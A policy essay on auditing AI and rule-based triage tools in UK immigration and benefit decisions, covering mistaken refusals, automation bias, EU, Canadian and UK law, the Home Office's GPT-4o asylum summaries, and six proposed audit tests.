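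## Oversight of AI triage when refused cases have no outcome

Inspectors, regulators and judges usually have to work from the files that officials already keep. Auditors can use these files to check whether staff and software applied the published rules, whether each risk profile had a current authorisation, and whether officers' reasons match the evidence. If some officers could not see the tool's ratings, auditors can also measure how much the ratings changed decisions. But no file shows whether a refused applicant would have gone home on time, so a tool can pass such an audit even if officers wrongly refuse many applicants.

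A refusal rate alone cannot show whether a system is too lenient or too strict, because the right rate depends on how many applicants would break the rules. In the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Work of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration* (2025), Lord Filkin suggested that the small number of refused ETAs, Britain's travel authorisations, meant that the criteria were "rather soft". David Bolt, then the chief inspector, said that this was how it appeared, though he had not examined the system in detail. If only one ETA applicant in 1,000 would break the rules, a refusal rate of 0.1% could be exactly right. At a rate of 5%, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistaken.

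### Safeguards that miss mistaken refusals

An agency can improve its accuracy on approved cases by making more mistaken refusals. Suppose officers approve 800 people, of whom 40 (5%) breach the terms of entry. The next year, with similar applicants, they refuse 100 more people, 10 of whom would have breached. The breach rate among approved applicants falls to 4.3% (30 of 700), and 90 people who would have complied are refused visas.

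Agreement between officers and the tool is also ambiguous. Suppose officers who cannot see the rating agree with it in 80 of 100 cases, and officers who can see it agree in 95. The 15 extra agreements are due to seeing the rating, so only the lower figure is evidence of its quality. Even that figure may reflect a mistaken belief that the officers share with the people who wrote the rules.

A second official's review has a similar limit. Home Office policy is to review 10% of visit visa decisions, although ICIBI found that the number of reviews depended on staffing. In one case, an officer refused a two-month visit to a friend without extra checks. A manager reviewed the whole case but did not notice that the refusal notice did not cite the right rules for its reasons. The Home Office accepted that the notice should have cited another rule. A better review might have caught the error, but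 it could not have established from the same papers whether the applicant would have gone home.

A low rate of successful appeals can mean that officials make few mistakes or that few people appeal. Suppose officers refuse 1,000 people, 500 of them mistakenly. If only ten of those 500 appeal and half of them win, officials overturn five refusals. They would also overturn five if only ten refusals were mistaken and half of those ten people appealed and won. Legal Action Group, writing about a Home Office tool that triages marriages for investigation, says that people cannot challenge automation unless they know it played a part and understand how it works.

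### Do officials follow risk ratings?

Governments often answer such criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. That protects applicants only if the official can recognise a bad rating and is willing to depart from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two ways human review can fail. People may follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong (automation bias), or reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Earlier studies found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on a tool, and that being accountable to others for a decision can reduce it. Visa officers work under considerable time pressure and, unlike elected judges, are unknown to the public.

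In a 1999 simulated-flight experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants without a computer aid responded to 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to flag these events responded to only 59%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bail experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave 554 online workers, not judges, a pretrial case file with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from this and similar research that people usually misjudge when to depart from a tool's advice.

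Evidence from officials is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants on a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. The civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They also showed no sign of following advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, although members of the public had done so in an earlier round with 904 participants. But the civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful. The result also doesn't mean that they ignored the algorithm's advice, since a warning from a computer might influence a visa officer as much as one from a colleague.

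The most useful design for visa offices comes from a bail study in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 on 1,891 cases. In about half of them, chosen effectively at random, a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Visa officers might react differently, but the trial shows that officials can hide ratings in some real cases and measure what difference the ratings make.

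A tool's influence on decisions can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A single trial at launch would therefore not show how officers behave three years later.

The best evidence for human oversight comes from the Allegheny County child-protection hotline, where a technical fault caused a tool to display some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These staff had other information, including what callers had told them. A visa officer who has six minutes and makes no phone calls has much less information to use in correcting a rating. No published experiment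 appears to have tested visa officers by hiding risk ratings from some of them.

### What the law requires

The EU, Canada and the UK generally do not require governments to estimate how many refusals are mistaken, though some of their rules come close.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if authorities use them to assess a traveller's risk of irregular migration or to help examine visa and asylum applications. Developers of these systems must look for gaps in their data and for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also limit feedback loops. A regulator could reasonably read these duties as requiring developers to disclose that their data has no outcomes for refused applicants. But the Act does not specifically require anyone to obtain or estimate those outcomes.

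These duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for migration systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Some triage tools may be exempt altogether, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It is unclear whether IOB, the Dutch visa system, is exempt, because officials wrote its rules but it also draws profiles from past cases. Feedback from refusals can distort a tool whether or not people wrote all its rules.

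In *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (C-817/19, 2022), the EU's highest court considered a law under which authorities screen airline passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five in six automated matches to be wrong. It required individual human review of matches, and regular review of the screening criteria to reduce such false positives.

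The court could cite a figure for false positives because officials had checked people after the system flagged them. Few visa refusals are checked this way, and no check can show what the applicant would have done after arrival. The ruling concerns police use of passenger data, not visas, although its reasoning could influence cases about similar profiling at borders.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the ruling also bars self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". This ban would not have prevented the feedback alleged in the 2020 challenge to Britain's Streaming Tool, because officials updated the nationality list themselves.

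Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, expressly covers rule-based systems and applies even when a tool only assists an official. Departments must assess a system's likely impact, test its data for unintended bias, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. The monitoring duty comes close to what is needed, but it does not explicitly require departments to examine what refused people would have done. A department could monitor approval rates, delays and the conduct of visitors it admitted and still learn nothing about mistaken refusals.

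The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In a 2020 case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A department therefore cannot use its own failure to check for bias as a defence. But the duty concerns how a department makes decisions, and does not set a maximum error rate or require an estimate of mistaken refusals.

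Even a careful equality assessment can contain unsupported claims. *ICIBI* found that the assessments for CARS, Britain's visa routing tool, predicted "minimal" effects on service, although complex applications took longer. They also predicted that the public would probably welcome the profiles, but the inspectors did not know whether the Home Office had asked anyone. The inspectors made five recommendations, none of which was to estimate mistaken refusals, and the Home Office (2023) responded that it had already carried out four of them.

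Britain also has a public register of algorithms. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people, including by triage. The policy is not statutory, and it also covers tools that do not use AI. In *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Malhotra (2024) stated that CARS does not use AI. A record for CARS nonetheless appeared that December, as the UK government's *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* announced. The policy does not require departments to estimate how many people these tools wrongly disadvantage.

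### Asylum summaries and the 0.3% check

The Home Office has also done little checking where errors would be easy to find. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise asylum interviews and to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries. These tools do not triage claims, and anyone with the transcript can check whether a summary is accurate, so no outcome is missing as it is for refused cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that specialists had checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

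Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of the 203 summaries checked in one review failed. In a second review, 30 of 56 failed. Officials had removed 9% of summaries from the earlier pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The 203 summaries are an estimated 0.3% of the total, based on about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

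How specialists chose the 203 summaries and what they counted as a failure matter more than the small percentage they reviewed. If they chose the summaries at random, the overall failure rate was probably between about 17% and 28%, which is precise enough to cause concern. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's marking rules. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or is factually inconsistent. Reviewers also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on this does not in itself make it fail. The 22% may therefore exclude summaries with serious omissions. It is also not clearly comparable with the pilot's 9%, so the figures do not prove that the tool got worse.

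Ministers reply that caseworkers still read all the evidence. The Home Office says it is completing the missing register entries retrospectively because development of the tools began before entries became mandatory. It has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a weak reason, since every asylum caseworker has had the summarising tool since April 2026 and an early audit could prevent errors in later cases.

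The department also says that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript. Illingworth points out that the pilot measured this as time saved reviewing the transcript itself. A summary might help a caseworker read faster without missing much, but a caseworker who reads less closely is less likely to notice what the summary left out. Claimants could help find such errors, but the Home Office does not tell them it used the tool.

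### Secrecy and gaming

Forgers could exploit published criteria, which is a good reason to keep some details of a tool secret. IPIC is a Home Office tool that helps choose immigration cases for action. The information regulator, the ICO, accepted redactions to documents about IPIC and ordered no further disclosure.

The risk of gaming depends on what the government reveals. An applicant can change the length of a planned trip on a form more easily than she can change where she was born. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, another Open Rights Group report, argues that British immigration tools operate in "near-total secrecy" and that officials routinely cite national security when refusing information requests. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, outsiders cannot tell whether Cerberus, a border risk-assessment programme,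 uses written rules or machine learning. Knowing which it uses would, on its own, be of little use to a smuggler, but an auditor needs that information to decide what to test.

The government can usually withhold sensitive details without hiding the whole system. Its own transparency policy recommends describing a tool in broader terms where details could help people game it, and complete secrecy is expected to be unusual. The EU court similarly ruled that authorities screening passengers may keep the exact criteria from a traveller at first, but must explain the system well enough for her to decide whether to go to court, where the judge must be able to examine the criteria. A visa authority could likewise show auditors the full rules while publishing only totals for each type of profile, perhaps after a year's delay.

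### Tests for any high-stakes triage

An auditor can require better evidence without knowing what refused people would have done if admitted. This applies whether the tool is a trained model or a list of rules.

1. Name the label and count who lacks it. If a profile predicts asylum claims by visa holders, everyone whom officers refused lacks the label. The agency should report the number for each profile, because it determines how wide the worst-case range is.

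2. Keep the system's own refusals out of its risk data, or justify each use. A confirmed forgery may be a justified exception if the agency also records how many applications it checked and how it chose them. The auditor should recalculate the risk list without refusals. Any nationality that drops off was there only because of past refusals.

3. Log the rating, the version of the rules and the officer's reasons. CARS gave applicants credit for certain travel in the past seven years when the published policy said five, according to *ICIBI*. The Home Office reasonably explained that the change made up for the pandemic, but an auditor relying on the published rule would have misunderstood the routing. Officers should also record a provisional decision before they see the rating. A standard sentence saying that they considered it, as in some CARS cases, cannot show whether it changed their minds.

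4. Hide the rating from some officers at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in refusal rates, an agency needs about 1,570 cases in each group if roughly half end in refusal. According to ICIBI, CARS routed 2,660 of the applications received on a single day in November 2022 as complex, so at that rate it would take little more than a day to fill both groups. Because complex cases go to a higher grade, the agency would also have to mix in some non-complex ones, or officers could guess the rating from the queue.

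5. Send a random sample of refusals to independent reviewers. They should not see the rating or the original decision, and should be able to telephone banks and employers. Reviewing 400 refusals would give the share that they would have approved to within five percentage points. This measures poorly supported refusals, not mistaken ones, which only something like random admission could measure directly.

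6. Give every profile an expiry date. The profile should lapse automatically unless the agency renews it using evidence that its own extra scrutiny did not produce, such as the results of random checks. Applicants would then get the ordinary checks, not automatic approval. For a small group, the agency may need to combine several years of results, and should say how uncertain they are.

Someone also needs the power to require these tests. Bolt told the Lords committee that the chief inspector cannot sanction the Home Office or require it to do anything. He could afford only about 25 staff, and he could not publish his own reports, which by law the Home Secretary lays before Parliament. He could recommend a blind trial, but the department would have to agree. Bolt was not convinced that regulatory powers were the answer, and noted that a regulator would need far more staff. Parliament could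 instead require the Home Office to run the tests and let the inspectorate check the results.

### Benefit-fraud checks

British benefits officials also use risk scores. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a tool that assesses the fraud risk of advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to someone waiting for their first payment. Random checks can show how much fraud such a tool misses, as they do for customs searches.

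Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 20,000 requests, and checks find fraud in 100 of them. Officials also check 1,000 of the other requests, chosen at random, and find fraud in ten, which implies about 190 cases among the 19,000 unflagged requests. The tool therefore catches about a third of the fraud, and 900 of the 1,000 people it flags are honest. All six tests apply to this tool. For example, officials should not count a rejected request as fraud merely because a caseworker distrusted it, and they should find out whether caseworkers reject fewer requests when they cannot see the score.

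The analogy with visas fails when the label is something that is already true. The department can often check whether a claimant has used a false identity before it pays anything, so it can measure how many honest people its tool flags. A visa office cannot check today what a visitor will do in six months. But if the label is whether someone takes the advance and then abandons the claim, the outcome is again missing for anyone refused an advance, because they had no advance to take.

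The risks differ too. Someone whose advance is delayed may be unable to buy food or pay rent that week, so even a random check can seriously harm an honest claimant unless officials pay while they investigate. But the department can limit its losses by capping the size of the loan. If it paid a few hundred flagged claimants chosen at random, it would know beforehand the most it could lose on those loans, which a government cannot know when it admits visa applicants it would otherwise refuse.
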